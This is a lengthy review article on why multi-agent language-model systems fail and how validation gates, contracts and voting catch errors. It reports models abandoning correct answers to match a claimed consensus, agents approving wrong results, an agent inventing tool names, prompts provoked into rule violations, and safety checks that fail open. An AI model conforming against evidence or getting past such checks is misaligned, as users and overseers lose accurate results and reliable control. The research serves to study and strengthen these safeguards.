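Agents can conform even without seeing a majority. The research group NERDS (2026) at the IT University of Copenhagen paired agents at random, rewarded them for picking the same word, and showed each agent only its own recent rounds. Some populations settled on a word that their members disfavoured when asked alone. Larger populations were more predictable, but the size at which the outcome became practically certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

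The questions in those experiments had no right answers, so the results show conformity but can't show that it leads to error. Shehata and Li, of the University of Waterloo, used questions that do have right answers. They gave a single model a three-step verification task and a prompt claiming that several named auditor models had agreed on a contradictory answer. The newsletter article *How LLMs Compute the Right Answer, Then Match the Swarm’s Wrong One* describes the 22,500 runs, and its title gives the main finding. This is fairly direct evidence that the model yielded to the claimed consensus, because it had already worked out the right answer. But the auditors were only mentioned in the prompt, so the test doesn't show what happens when agents can argue back.

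The other two forecasting cases seem to result from group pressure. On a question about the oil price, where the correct answer turned out to be yes, the three set-ups without rounds of discussion gave yes a probability of 55% to 85%. A team that debated gave it 12%, and a team that had to reach consensus gave it 15%. The researchers interpret this as the debate suppressing a correct minority view. However, they inferred this by comparing set-ups, which doesn't show that any agent in the debate initially favoured yes.

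The third question was whether Renate Reinsve would get a Best Actress nomination, which she did. Four set-ups gave this a probability of 83% to 87%. The agents in the consensus team began with different forecasts and converged on 35%. Compromising is a poor method if some of the initial forecasts are wrong.

The consensus team also had the worst Brier score over all 100 questions, at 0.181, compared with 0.153 for the pipeline and 0.152 for the market's prices. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). None of the differences between set-ups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

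Models can agree more without becoming more accurate. Wei and colleagues had eight models review 1,404 conference papers, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026). When the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to those of human reviewers. Nine AI judges unanimously contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human ones. This difference is weaker evidence, because the conference had presumably relied on those human reviews.

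VentureBeat's *AI teams agreed on the wrong answer in 75% of debates* (2026) reports a more striking figure with weaker support. It is a sponsored article about tests by Outshift, a unit of Cisco, on teams of five agents. It doesn't identify the models or tasks, or give the number of debates. It also leaves out the error rate of one agent working alone, so readers can't tell whether discussion did great harm or the questions were hard.

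### How 3,211 debates went wrong

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) is the most detailed study of such discussions. It covered 7,300 tasks in medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other subjects. The teams usually had three, five or seven agents, built on open-weight models such as Llama, Mistral and GPT-OSS. In most tasks, the agents first answered alone, then read one another's answers, explanations and stated confidence, and could revise their own over up to five rounds.

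The teams got 3,543 tasks wrong, and 3,211 of those had gone beyond one round. GPT-5.4-nano did most of the labelling of these debates, with several labels allowed for each. Its labels matched those of human annotators well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false labels, where 1 is perfect) of 0.91 for the six main categories and 0.84 for the finer ones. The researchers also labelled 500 successful debates for comparison:

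| Category | What goes wrong | Failed debates | Successful debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | The group doesn't repair an error or keep a correction | 94% | 37% |
| Consensus | It settles too early, drifts or keeps switching | 93% | 51% |
| Coordination | A moderator, role or procedure adds to the problem | 53% | 14% |
| Evidence and tools | Agents don't find, share or correctly use evidence | 38% | 39% |
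| Reasoning | An agent misreads the task or guesses | 35% | 35% |
| Communication | Agents don't challenge or understand each other | 18% | 35% |

These shares exclude the programming tasks, for which the sample had no successful debates. Mistakes in reasoning and in the use of evidence were about as common in successful debates as in failed ones. Pitre and colleagues conclude that success depends on whether the group recovers from its mistakes.

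That conclusion follows partly from how the debates were labelled, because a group that ends with a wrong answer has nearly always failed to repair an error, whatever the reason. The labelling instructions also presupposed a failure in the failed debates but hid the outcome of the successful ones. The researchers blame this difference for the odd result that communication errors were more common in successful debates, and they interpret only the large gaps between failed and successful debates. The largest gap was for wrong framing that persists after a correction, which occurred in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones.

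In the first round, most errors were individual slips of reasoning or framing. The number of errors peaked in the second round, when agents first saw each other's answers, and errors of consensus became more common. Later rounds had fewer new errors, but a larger share of them were failures to recover. Groups corrected misread questions and unsupported assumptions fairly often, but a wrong framing or a premature consensus usually lasted to the end.

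Premature consensus also tended to come before other failures. After agreeing too early, the group went on to ignore a correction in 16.5% of debates, 1.6 times the rate in comparable debates without premature consensus. It ignored a tool's result in 11.6%, 2.8 times the comparable rate. Some groups ignored a correction first and then agreed too early, so these figures don't establish which causes which.

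Stated confidence gave the agents little basis for deciding when to defer to one another. On a 100-point scale, it rose by 5.5 points during debates that ended correctly and by 10.5 points during those that ended wrongly. By the last round, it averaged 93 in the debates that ended correctly and 89 in the others.

### Spotting a failing debate early

Pitre and colleagues trained a program to predict, after each round, whether one of three problems would begin in the next. It used 40 measures, such as how evenly the agents were split, who had changed their answer, and how confident they claimed to be. It didn't read their arguments. The test covered 304 debates, half of which had ended correctly:

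| Problem | Warnings that were right | Cases caught in time | Overall accuracy | Accuracy with no warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | 60% | 69% | 66% | 56% |
| Disagreement never resolved | 52% | 70% | 58% | 55% |
| No recovery after an agent answers "unknown" | 88% | 74% | 89% | 69% |

The paper's introduction describes the share of cases caught as very high, but 69% to 74% is not very high. A simple rule that warned whenever the agents disagreed caught 97% of the cases of premature consensus, but only 45% of its warnings were right. Since 44% of the debates had premature consensus, warning about every debate would have done about as well.

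"Unknown" is the easiest case because the warning sign is an agent openly declining to answer. Premature consensus is hard even to define. When a model labelled the debates twice, its two sets of labels agreed in only 81% of debates on whether premature consensus was present. The researchers suggest responding to a warning by checking evidence or asking the agents again, but they tested only the predictions, not whether either step would rescue the debate.

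### When the check is wrong

An agent can also be willing to question a result, examine it and approve it anyway. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* reports how often agents investigating IT incidents received the MAST label for this, incorrect verification:

| Model | Failed runs with incorrect verification | Successful runs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
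| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

This strong correlation doesn't show that the bad checks caused the failures, partly because a wrong final answer almost guarantees the label, as noted earlier. A difficult fault could also cause both the wrong diagnosis and the wrong check. And a bad check can be harmless, as in the successful runs, where the answer was already right.

The same study also suggests a different cause. The agents rarely ignored evidence they had, but they often failed to fetch evidence they needed. Checking the same material more carefully wouldn't have found the missing evidence.

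These agents also worked alone, so the figures don't measure whether agents accept each other's mistakes. When the researchers put the steps of the investigation in a better order, without adding information, the agents became 14% to 70% more likely to diagnose a fault correctly in most of their runs. Early wrong beliefs had lasted with no other agents present, so some of the persistent framing in the debates may come from how a model treats its own earlier text and not from group pressure.

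### When discussion corrects errors

Discussion often makes agents more accurate. *Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026) studied more than 10,000 communities of agents that exchanged messages and revised their opinions. On mathematics questions, communication raised accuracy, and agents with the correct answer influenced the others most. On political statements, communication often moved opinions to the right.

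The debates that Pitre and colleagues ran also corrected more than they spoiled, although the paper puts more weight on the failures. This table compares the majority's first answer with the group's final one:

| Tasks | Wrong majority corrected | Right majority overturned | Right at the start → at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance (FinQA) | 12.8% | 2.0% | 37% → 48% |
| Linked facts (HotpotQA) | 24.9% | 4.8% | 41% → 61% |
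| Linked facts (MuSiQue) | 16.3% | 1.8% | 21% → 36% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 13.2% | 1.4% | 54% → 66% |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 56.2% | 0.4% | 7% → 63% |
| Ethics | 3.3% | 12.3% | 71% → 62% |

The 7% in the medical row is suspiciously low, since an agent guessing among the listed options would be right more often. Part of that jump probably came from something other than discussion, perhaps the way the study counted first answers. In the other five rows, an average of 14% of debates corrected a wrong majority and 4% overturned a right one. Even so, a majority that started out wrong usually stayed wrong.

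Ethics was the only subject in which discussion did more harm than good. This fits Zou's contrast between mathematics and politics. A correct answer has an advantage if an agent can demonstrate it by redoing a sum or pointing to a passage, but in a dispute about values, the number of agents on each side may matter more.

Letting agents retrieve documents made the largest difference that Pitre and colleagues measured, cutting failures from 74.6% to 36.4% on the two sets of linked-fact questions. Some of this gain must come from better first answers rather than better discussion. Giving agents explicit roles, such as "Skeptic" or "Verifier", had no detectable effect.

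Debate among copies of the same model is less promising. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna found that unguided debate of this kind amplified errors and, on hard benchmarks, often did worse than one model working alone.

Larger teams didn't fail significantly less often, and they were more likely to override a correct minority. When only a minority started with the right answer, that answer prevailed about 41% of the time in teams of three and 12% in teams of seven. Teams that agreed in the first round, before seeing each other's answers, were right 82% of the time, compared with 46% for those that needed more rounds. Easy questions explain some of that gap, because agents agree on them at once.

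## How much do checks and typed contracts between stages catch?

A reviewing agent can miss the same errors as the agent it reviews, so many developers also check handoffs with ordinary code. A validation gate applies fixed rules to each output before the next stage can use it. Confident wording or agreement among agents can't change the result, but the gate catches only the errors that someone has written a rule for.

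### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

Software engineers have long written such rules as contracts between components. Bertrand Meyer, who described the method in a 1992 article, called it design by contract. It uses three kinds of condition:

- A precondition must hold before a component starts. A program that calculates an average, for example, needs at least one number.
- A postcondition must hold when the component finishes. The average must lie between the smallest and the largest number.
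- An invariant must stay true throughout. Calculating the average must not change the list of numbers.

The logic goes back to a 1969 paper by Tony Hoare. In Hoare's notation, {*P*} *C* {*Q*} means that if *P* holds before the program *C* runs, the postcondition *Q* holds afterwards. A developer can sometimes prove this for ordinary code from the code itself, but not for a language model, whose behaviour varies from run to run. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* that a postcondition on a model's reply holds only where the surrounding program checks it.

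Several recent designs adapt contracts to agents. *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) lists what each agent must receive and produce, such as a review log from a reviewer. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) separates what an agent may assume from what it must guarantee. If a policy service supplies valid authorisation, for instance, the agent must keep refunds within the authorised limit. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) turns preconditions into requirements for evidence and authority, and enforces invariants at a control point outside the agent.

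### A contract for the revenue figure

In the company report described earlier, the extraction stage misread a table in thousands of euros and passed on revenue of €48.2 billion instead of €48.2 million. A short contract for that handoff might contain these conditions:

1. Revenue is a number greater than zero.
2. The unit is "euros", "thousands of euros" or "millions of euros".
3. Revenue per employee is between €10,000 and €5 million.
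4. The output quotes the table's heading and its revenue row. Both quotes appear word for word in the accounts, and the number and unit match them.
5. Revenue is within 5% of the figure in the press release.
6. The company and the financial year are the same as in the investor's request.

Conditions 1 to 5 are postconditions of the extraction stage and preconditions of the calculation stage, so one program can check them for both. Condition 6 is an invariant, which the program checks again at every later handoff.

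The contract stops some versions of the wrong figure and lets others through:

| What the extraction stage sends | What catches it | What the check establishes |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence about revenue instead of the agreed fields | The program can't read it | The output parses |
| 48,200 without a unit | Condition 2 | It has the right fields and types |
| 48,200 in "millions of euros" | Condition 3, because 310 employees would bring in €155 million each | It obeys a business rule |
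| 42,800 in thousands, with two digits swapped | Condition 4, because the quoted row contains 48,200 | It agrees with the source |
| 43,000 in thousands, which is last year's figure | Condition 5 | It agrees with another record |
| 48,200 in thousands, from accounts and a press release that both overstate revenue | Nothing | |

Each check needs more information than the one before. A program can check whether text parses using only the text, and whether a field has the right type using a list of fields. To write the business rule, somebody has to know what revenue per employee is normal. To make the comparisons, the program needs the accounts and the press release, much as the claim-tracking defence by Xie and colleagues needed a knowledge base. No check of documents can establish that the company earned the money, which would take an audit.

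The original mistake is in the third row. A unit field doesn't catch it, because "millions of euros" is an allowed value. A quotation check catches it only if the quote includes the heading "in thousands of euros". If the contract required only the revenue row, the quote would be accurate but the unit would still be wrong. Last year's figure would also pass the quotation check, because the row lists both years.

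### Valid records with wrong values

Many developers stop at the second level, with a schema that lists the required fields and their types. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a schema misses. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini 300 synthetic business cases, such as invoices to read and support requests to route. Six Python implementations ran each case three times, for a total of 5,400 runs. Five used a library (PydanticAI, LangGraph, DSPy, CrewAI or Agno), and the sixth called the model provider's API directly.

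For each output, a program first checked the schema and then scored the content from 0 to 1. It flagged scores below 0.99:

| Task | Outputs with a valid schema | Flagged as wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering policy questions | 609 | 370 | 61% |
| Extracting fields from documents | 1,194 | 642 | 54% |
| Routing support requests | 551 | 175 | 32% |
| Writing database queries | 600 | 94 | 16% |
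| Summarising reports | 737 | 9 | 1% |

Overall, the program flagged 35% of the outputs with a valid schema. A single incorrect field was enough for a flag, so this doesn't mean that a third of the information was wrong. With PydanticAI, every extracted record had a valid schema, and the average score was 0.92. People haven't yet reviewed the flags, so Shapiro and colleagues call them candidates rather than confirmed errors. GPT-4o-mini is far behind the models of late 2026, which probably make fewer such mistakes, but the schema would still accept the ones they make.

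The comparison between implementations is much less reliable. PydanticAI and LangGraph produced a valid schema every time, while the direct call did so only 38.8% of the time. But the direct call succeeded every time in a smaller test with 25 cases, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. In the main run, the direct call's success rate was 33.3% on three of the five tasks. Since each case ran three times, a technical problem may have made two of the three repetitions fail.

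Shapiro and colleagues also added business rules to the PydanticAI version. The average score rose by about 0.01 on policy questions and support requests and stayed the same on database queries. Scores without the rules were already between 0.87 and 0.97, which left little room for improvement, but the rules evidently didn't cover most of the remaining errors.

### Maat's seven gates

Maat, a commercial product from the company SynWe, goes beyond schemas. It compares every handoff with a stored contract that contains facts such as approved prices, payout limits and customer identities. No language model takes part in the checking, so the same handoff always gets the same verdict if the software and settings stay the same. According to *Maat*, the system has seven gates:

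1. Plan validation checks the workflow's plan.
2. Handoff validation checks each output, including whether the required fields are there.
3. Depth control sets how thorough the checks are.
4. Role adherence checks that agents stay within their roles.
5. Health monitoring watches whether agents are still working properly.
6. A circuit breaker deals with agents that keep failing.
7. Consistency checking compares names, identifiers and values across handoffs.

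Business rules add another check to these gates. In a demonstration, a pricing agent applied a 40% discount although the contract allowed only 10%. The output was well formed and the arithmetic was correct, so only a business rule could catch the error.

Maat was tested in six simulated workflows, including hospital triage, insurance claims and software development. Each had 6 to 15 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the testers corrupted data that the agents relied on. The errors Maat caught included an insurance payout of €1,310 where the policy allowed €810, and a product with three different prices in three online shops.

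Maat could stop the workflow in 174 of the 522 trials, and it did so 94 times. SynWe reviewed all 94 stops by hand. In 45 cases Maat had caught the inserted error, and in 13 it had caught an error that nobody had inserted. One stop was a legitimate request for human help. The other 35, or 37%, were false alarms on correct work.

Faults in Maat's own rules and software caused all 35:

- In 22 cases, the circuit breaker remembered failures from earlier trials and switched to the strictest checks. These demanded a record of sources but looked for it in only one place.
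- In 8 cases, Maat treated a legitimately empty answer, such as "no declared allergies", as missing work.
- In 4 cases, an agent correctly refused an insurance claim, but Maat expected a payout.
- In 1 case, Maat read transaction counts as tax rates.

The first version of the paper reported better results with Maat in all six workflows. But in three of them, the scoring program had given full marks for any early stop, so false alarms counted as successes. The corrected version withdraws the claim. If false alarms count as failures, the workflows did worse with Maat than without it in four of the six domains. If runs with unexplained stops are left out, scores rose by 8% to 29% with Maat in five domains and barely changed in software development. This comparison overstates Maat's benefit because it leaves out most of the runs in which Maat did harm. SynWe has since fixed the faults, but has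 tested the fixes only on saved outputs.

The paper also describes errors that Maat can't detect. A false statement passes if it breaks no rule in the contract, so Maat would miss an invented explanation for a drop in sales. It also helps little when there is no authoritative record to compare with. The six workflows mainly tested handoff validation, consistency checking and business rules. Three other gates were tested separately, and the evidence for role checking is limited.

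### The arithmetic of a gate

By the serial formula given earlier, five stages that each make an error on 5% of tasks produce a correct report 77% of the time. Now add a gate after each stage that catches and repairs 80% of errors. If *e* is the error rate, *c* the share of errors repaired and *N* the number of stages, the report is right with probability

[1 − *e*(1 − *c*)]ᴺ = (1 − 0.05 × 0.2)⁵ = 0.99⁵ = 95%

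This assumes that a gate never rejects correct work. Suppose instead that it also rejects 5% of correct outputs. A fixed rule will reject the same output again if the stage resubmits it, so let each of these rejections end the run. A stage then delivers a correct result with probability 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.04 = 94.25%, where 0.04 is the share of outputs that were wrong and got repaired. Over five stages, the outcomes are:

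| | Correct report | Wrong report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gates | 77% | 23% | 0% |
| Gates without false rejections | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Gates that reject 5% of correct outputs | 74% | 4% | 22% |

With these false rejections, the investor gets slightly fewer correct reports than with no gates. The number would be the same at a false-rejection rate of 4.2%. Whether the gates are still worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong report is than no report. For a payment or a medical decision, replacing most of the wrong results with stopped runs may be well worth the small loss of correct ones.

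A 5% false-rejection rate does so much damage because correct outputs are far more common than wrong ones. Out of 100 outputs, the gate rejects 4 of the 5 wrong ones and almost 5 of the 95 correct ones, so more than half of its alarms are false. As models improve and errors become rarer, the share of false alarms will grow unless developers also make the rules more precise.

The calculation also assumes that a gate is equally likely to catch every error. But a checker may miss the kinds of errors that the stage makes, for example if both are copies of one model and misread tables in the same way. Suppose the checker can't detect half of the errors and repairs 80% of the rest. It then repairs 40% overall, so each stage is still wrong 3% of the time and the report is right 0.97⁵ = 86% of the time. Adding a second checker of the same kind raises this only to 88%, because it can't detect that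 half either.

Checking with code avoids the blind spots that come from using the same model for both the work and the check, and so avoids some of the wrong verifications described earlier. But code can still miss unit errors if one developer wrote both the extraction instructions and the rules and forgot about units in both.

### The validation gap

A run in which every gate reports success can still contain errors. Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, calls the difference the validation gap and gives a bound for it. Wei's proposed system, which exists only as a design, counts a step as finished only when its output passes a contract. Let *p*ᵥ be the probability that a pass at step *v* is justified. If the checks err independently and every step has passed, then

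P(every output is correct) ≥ the product of all the *p*ᵥ

If five checks are each right 98% of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right on 0.98⁵ = 90% of tasks. With twenty checks, the figure is 67%. Independence matters little when the chain is short. Even if no two checks err on the same task, five checks with a 2% error rate can spoil at most 10% of tasks, which leaves 90%. With twenty checks, that minimum falls to 60%.

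The harder problem is finding *p*ᵥ, because it depends on the stage's error rate as well as on the check. Suppose a check rejects 80% of wrong outputs and accepts all correct ones. If the stage makes an error 5% of the time, 95 correct outputs and 1 wrong one pass out of every 100, so a pass is justified 99% of the time. If the stage makes an error 20% of the time, 80 correct outputs and 4 wrong ones pass, so a pass is justified 95% of the time. Over five stages, the same check supports a guarantee of 95% at the lower error rate and 78% at the higher one. An engineer therefore can't measure *p*ᵥ in one pipeline and assume it holds in another.

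Wei puts *p*ᵥ close to 1 for checks of format and lower for checks of meaning, especially if a language model does the checking. The value for format checks holds only if "correct" means correctly formatted. A check that the unit field contains an allowed unit could work perfectly and still pass €48.2 billion every time.

Wei suggests using code for the most consequential checks and asking people to review critical steps. Wei also expects wrong inputs to make later steps fail, which would reveal that an earlier check had wrongly passed them. This is too optimistic, because the calculation stage in the company report accepts the wrong revenue and runs without error.

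### What developers check in practice

Weng and colleagues examined the code of 40 popular open-source agent systems, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They found 496 call sites, places where a program sends a request to a model and acts on the reply. Almost half of the replies either could determine what the program did next or ran as code. Most of these never reached a person. In six systems, models passed text to other models in chains of up to 12 steps.

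Code enforced 78% of the 5,017 constraints found on these calls. But for 67% of the constraints on the request itself, developers relied only on asking the model to comply. Code could easily have tested 268 of these, such as limits on the length of a list.

After a call, programs did more to keep going than to test whether the reply was acceptable:

| What the code does with a reply | Number of constraints |
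|---|---|
| Extracts and tidies the usable part | 557 |
| Handles errors and retries | 479 |
| Checks the schema and types | 284 |
| Checks for allowed values or a plausible range | 114 |

The last row is the kind of check that would have stopped the misread revenue.

Weng and colleagues found 23 systems in which they could compare calls that decide what the program does with other calls. In 18 of them, the calls that led to decisions had no stronger protection than the others.

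The researchers also estimated how many constraints were missing. One AI agent described what each call had to achieve, and a second agent, which never saw the code, used that description to work out the necessary constraints. Human reviewers checked the results. By this standard, 63% of the 2,699 expected constraints weren't fully met. Although 82% of call sites had checks both before and after the call, only 5.3% met every expected constraint.

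The 5.3% sounds worse than it is, because a call site failed if even one constraint was only partly met. Other analysts might also have expected somewhat different constraints. Most gaps had no security consequences. The researchers traced 114 gaps to 60 weaknesses that someone could exploit or a model error could set off, and they triggered 38 of these weaknesses. Small code changes stopped all 38 original exploits. Many of these tests involved an attacker, but in one system the model invented tool names without any attack, and the program ran the tools because it didn't check the names against the list of available tools.

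Several systems had a check that approved the output when the check itself failed, which engineers call failing open. STORM, which writes encyclopedia-style articles, asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and rejects it only if the answer begins with "No". If the model writes "no" in lower case or declines to answer, STORM approves the topic. Gemini CLI has an optional safety check that approves an action if the model's reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request fails. Testing with only well-formed replies would not reveal either flaw.

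### What happens after a rejection

The value of a gate depends on what the program does when an output fails. Ahn and Kim (2026), in *From Prompts to Contracts*, tested this with an agent that writes briefings about Korean companies. It must not recommend buying or selling shares, or reveal internal record numbers. They used Claude Sonnet 4 and 40 questions, ten of which tried to provoke a violation, and ran each question three times under three conditions:

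| How the rules were enforced | Violations that reached the reader | Usable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt only | 30 | 120 of 120 |
| A separate filter that can edit or refuse | 0 | 88 of 120 |
| A gate with a fallback | 0 | 120 of 120 |

The fallback was a simple program that filled a template with approved statements, without using a model. All 30 violations occurred on the questions designed to provoke them, so the prompt was enough for the ordinary questions in this test. The filter's weaker result looks worse than it was, because 28 of the 32 answers it blocked were to the provocative questions, where a refusal may be acceptable. The count of usable answers seems to include every answer that wasn't blocked, since the 120 in the first row include the 30 violations. Ahn and Kim didn't test whether the approved statements were true. Few pipelines can fall back on a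 template, because it suits a briefing built from known facts but not a new piece of code.

Another option is to return the error message to the model and let it try again. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) describes a system that collects the error messages from each attempt so that the model doesn't repeat a mistake. Retrying requires extra calls and may achieve little. In a small test by Shapiro and colleagues, allowing retries raised CrewAI's average number of calls from 1 to 2.2 without improving its results.

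If Leoveanu-Condrei's system runs out of attempts, it can return a safe default or the output that never passed the check. Returning that output keeps the work moving, but the output needs to be marked as unvalidated for the next stage, because otherwise the check only delays the error.

Stopping a workflow early can save money because later agents never run. In the corrected results for Maat, the cost of model calls fell by about half in the financial and insurance workflows. But stopping correct work also saves money, and those stops accounted for much of the saving first reported for the hospital and financial workflows.

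Leoveanu-Condrei warns that a contract can be too strict as well as too loose. The limit of €5 million in revenue per employee would suit most companies, but a small firm that trades oil cargoes can far exceed it. The gate would reject that firm's accounts every time, even when the extraction stage had read them correctly. Raising the limit to €200 million would let the firm through, but also the original error of €155 million per employee. A separate limit for each industry would work better, but somebody would have to maintain the list, and a company in the wrong category would again trigger a false alarm.

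For new contracts, SynWe recommends a warning mode, in which Maat records what it would have stopped but lets the work continue. Developers can then compare the warnings with the finished work before they let the gate block anything. For the revenue limit, a few weeks of warnings would show how many of the companies are oil traders, but the misread figures would still reach investors during that time unless a person reviewed them.

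## Which designs keep a fault inside one component?

Redundancy, isolation and recovery can limit the damage from an error that nobody predicted, unlike validation gates. With redundancy, several components do the same step and a program compares their answers. Isolation restricts what a faulty component can reach, and recovery returns the system to a state from before the fault. Engineers used all three long before language models existed.

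### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, printed in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann proposed a way to build a dependable machine from parts that sometimes malfunction. Three copies of a machine run on the same input, and a "majority organ" returns whichever answer at least two copies gave.

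The majority organ can malfunction too. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, and the organ malfunctions with probability ε, the final output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The second bracket is the chance that at least two of the three copies are wrong. If each copy is wrong 10% of the time and the organ is perfect, the output is wrong 2.8% of the time. If the organ malfunctions 1% of the time, this rises to 3.7%. A machine can't be more reliable than the last part that handles its output, so voting doesn't help if the copies are also wrong only 1% of the time. The output is then wrong 1.03% of the time, slightly more often than a single copy.

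In a machine with many steps that votes at each one, the error rate settles at a stable level, which is about 10% when each component malfunctions 8% of the time. If components malfunction a sixth of the time or more, the output eventually becomes no better than a coin toss.

The method also requires many parts, because the number roughly triples with each layer. A machine ten layers deep would need about 59,000, and von Neumann called the procedure impractical. His alternative was to carry each signal on a bundle of lines and read it as "yes" if nearly all of them are active. Extra components along the way push the lines in each bundle back towards being all active or all inactive.

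### How a common cause weakens a vote

These calculations assume that the copies err independently. Suppose instead that three voters are each wrong 10% of the time and that half of each one's errors have a common cause, such as a wrong line in their shared instructions. The common cause misleads all three on 5% of tasks. On the other 95%, each errs independently with probability 0.0526, which brings its total to 10%. The majority is then wrong with probability

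0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.0526² − 2 × 0.0526³) = 5.8%

This is twice the rate for independent voters. When one cause defeats several supposedly independent components, engineers call this a common-mode failure. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of model for a team of nine agents.

Errors can also coincide because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose that each voter is wrong on 82% of the hardest tenth of tasks and 2% of the rest, which again averages 10%. Even if the voters err independently on each task, voting barely helps:

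| Number of voters | Independent errors | Half of errors from a common cause | Most errors on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 5.0% | 9.9% |

Adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely on hard tasks, where a voter is more likely to be wrong than right. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as the number of voters grows, the overall error rate approaches the share of these tasks, which is 5% in the third column and 10% in the fourth.

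The table applies when all the wrong voters give the same answer, as they must on a yes-or-no question. If their answers differ, the correct answer can win with fewer than half the votes.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model.

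For every move, the program collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. If a single answer is right with probability *p* and competes with only one wrong alternative, the right one wins a race to a lead of *k* votes with probability

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

If one answer in a thousand is wrong, a run without voting would make about 1,050 errors. Requiring a lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one decision in a billion. The whole run then has a 99.9% chance of finishing with no errors, and the actual run had none.

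The program also discarded any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Long answers were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for short ones. Without these discards, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than would be expected if errors were independent. Even with them, one move took 18 rounds to settle.

The puzzle suited the method because every move had one correct answer, which a program could compare exactly, and the prompt supplied the strategy. If the strategy had been wrong, every voter would have followed it. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary code can solve the puzzle and that open-ended planning remains to be tested.

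Voting also multiplied the cost, since each move needed at least three calls, for a total of more than three million. The required vote lead grows slowly as the task gets longer. But if each agent handles several moves, the cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per agent, because long answers seldom match exactly.

### A failure rate that nobody counted

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, describe a voting system for business tasks, such as checking invoices, where correct answers can differ in wording. They work for Lyzr, which sells agent software. The system works in four steps:

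1. A planner splits the work into small tasks.
2. Five agents do each task, preferably on different models.
3. A program groups answers with similar meanings, so "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as the same vote.
4. If the largest group has at least 60% of the votes, a language model picks the best answer from it. Otherwise, the system adds four agents at a time, up to a total of 13.

When the program groups answers by meaning, it could count "€48.2 million" and "€48.2 billion" as the same answer because the phrases are similar. The last step also relies on a language model, and no later vote corrects that model's mistakes.

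The paper reports 3.4 errors per million tasks, compared with 50,000 for a single GPT-4o-mini agent. According to its appendix, these rates were calculated from the formula for independent errors, not measured by counting mistakes. The formula gives about 1.0 error per million for 13 voters, rather than 3.4, which is the target of Six Sigma, a manufacturing quality standard.

Confirming such a low rate by testing would take nearly 900,000 tasks in a row without an error. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that tests can't establish the extremely low failure rates required of life-critical software, or show that separate versions fail independently at those rates.

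Patel and colleagues also give a formula for correlated errors. Using 0.08, their estimate of the correlation between different model families, the formula gives about 4,000 errors per million. That would still be a twelvefold improvement on a single agent, but it is over a thousand times the headline rate. They claim that 11 voters could meet the target with a correlation of up to 0.99, but by their formula 11 voters miss it even with no correlation. The method requires tasks with one objectively correct answer, and they advise against using it for creative or subjective work.

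### Separately written programs fail together

Knight and Leveson reported the best-known test of independence in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write the same program without discussing it. The program had to determine from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor.

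The programs were individually very reliable. In a million random tests, six never failed and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 expected if their failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Students at different universities had made the same mistakes in geometry. For example, more than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero.

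Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) with 48 programs written by AI agents. The agents used models from several companies and wrote in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected. Many programs made the same error of drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

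Voting in groups of three still lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131 by removing unusual mistakes. More than half of the original average came from a single bad program, which two better ones could outvote. Of all possible trios, 68% never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The other trios failed on 416 inputs on average, which suggests that nearly all of them had at least two programs with the same common fault, which voting could not remove.

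Cost used to be the main objection to this method, since writing *N* versions cost about *N* times as much as writing one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that language models have made extra versions much cheaper.

### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

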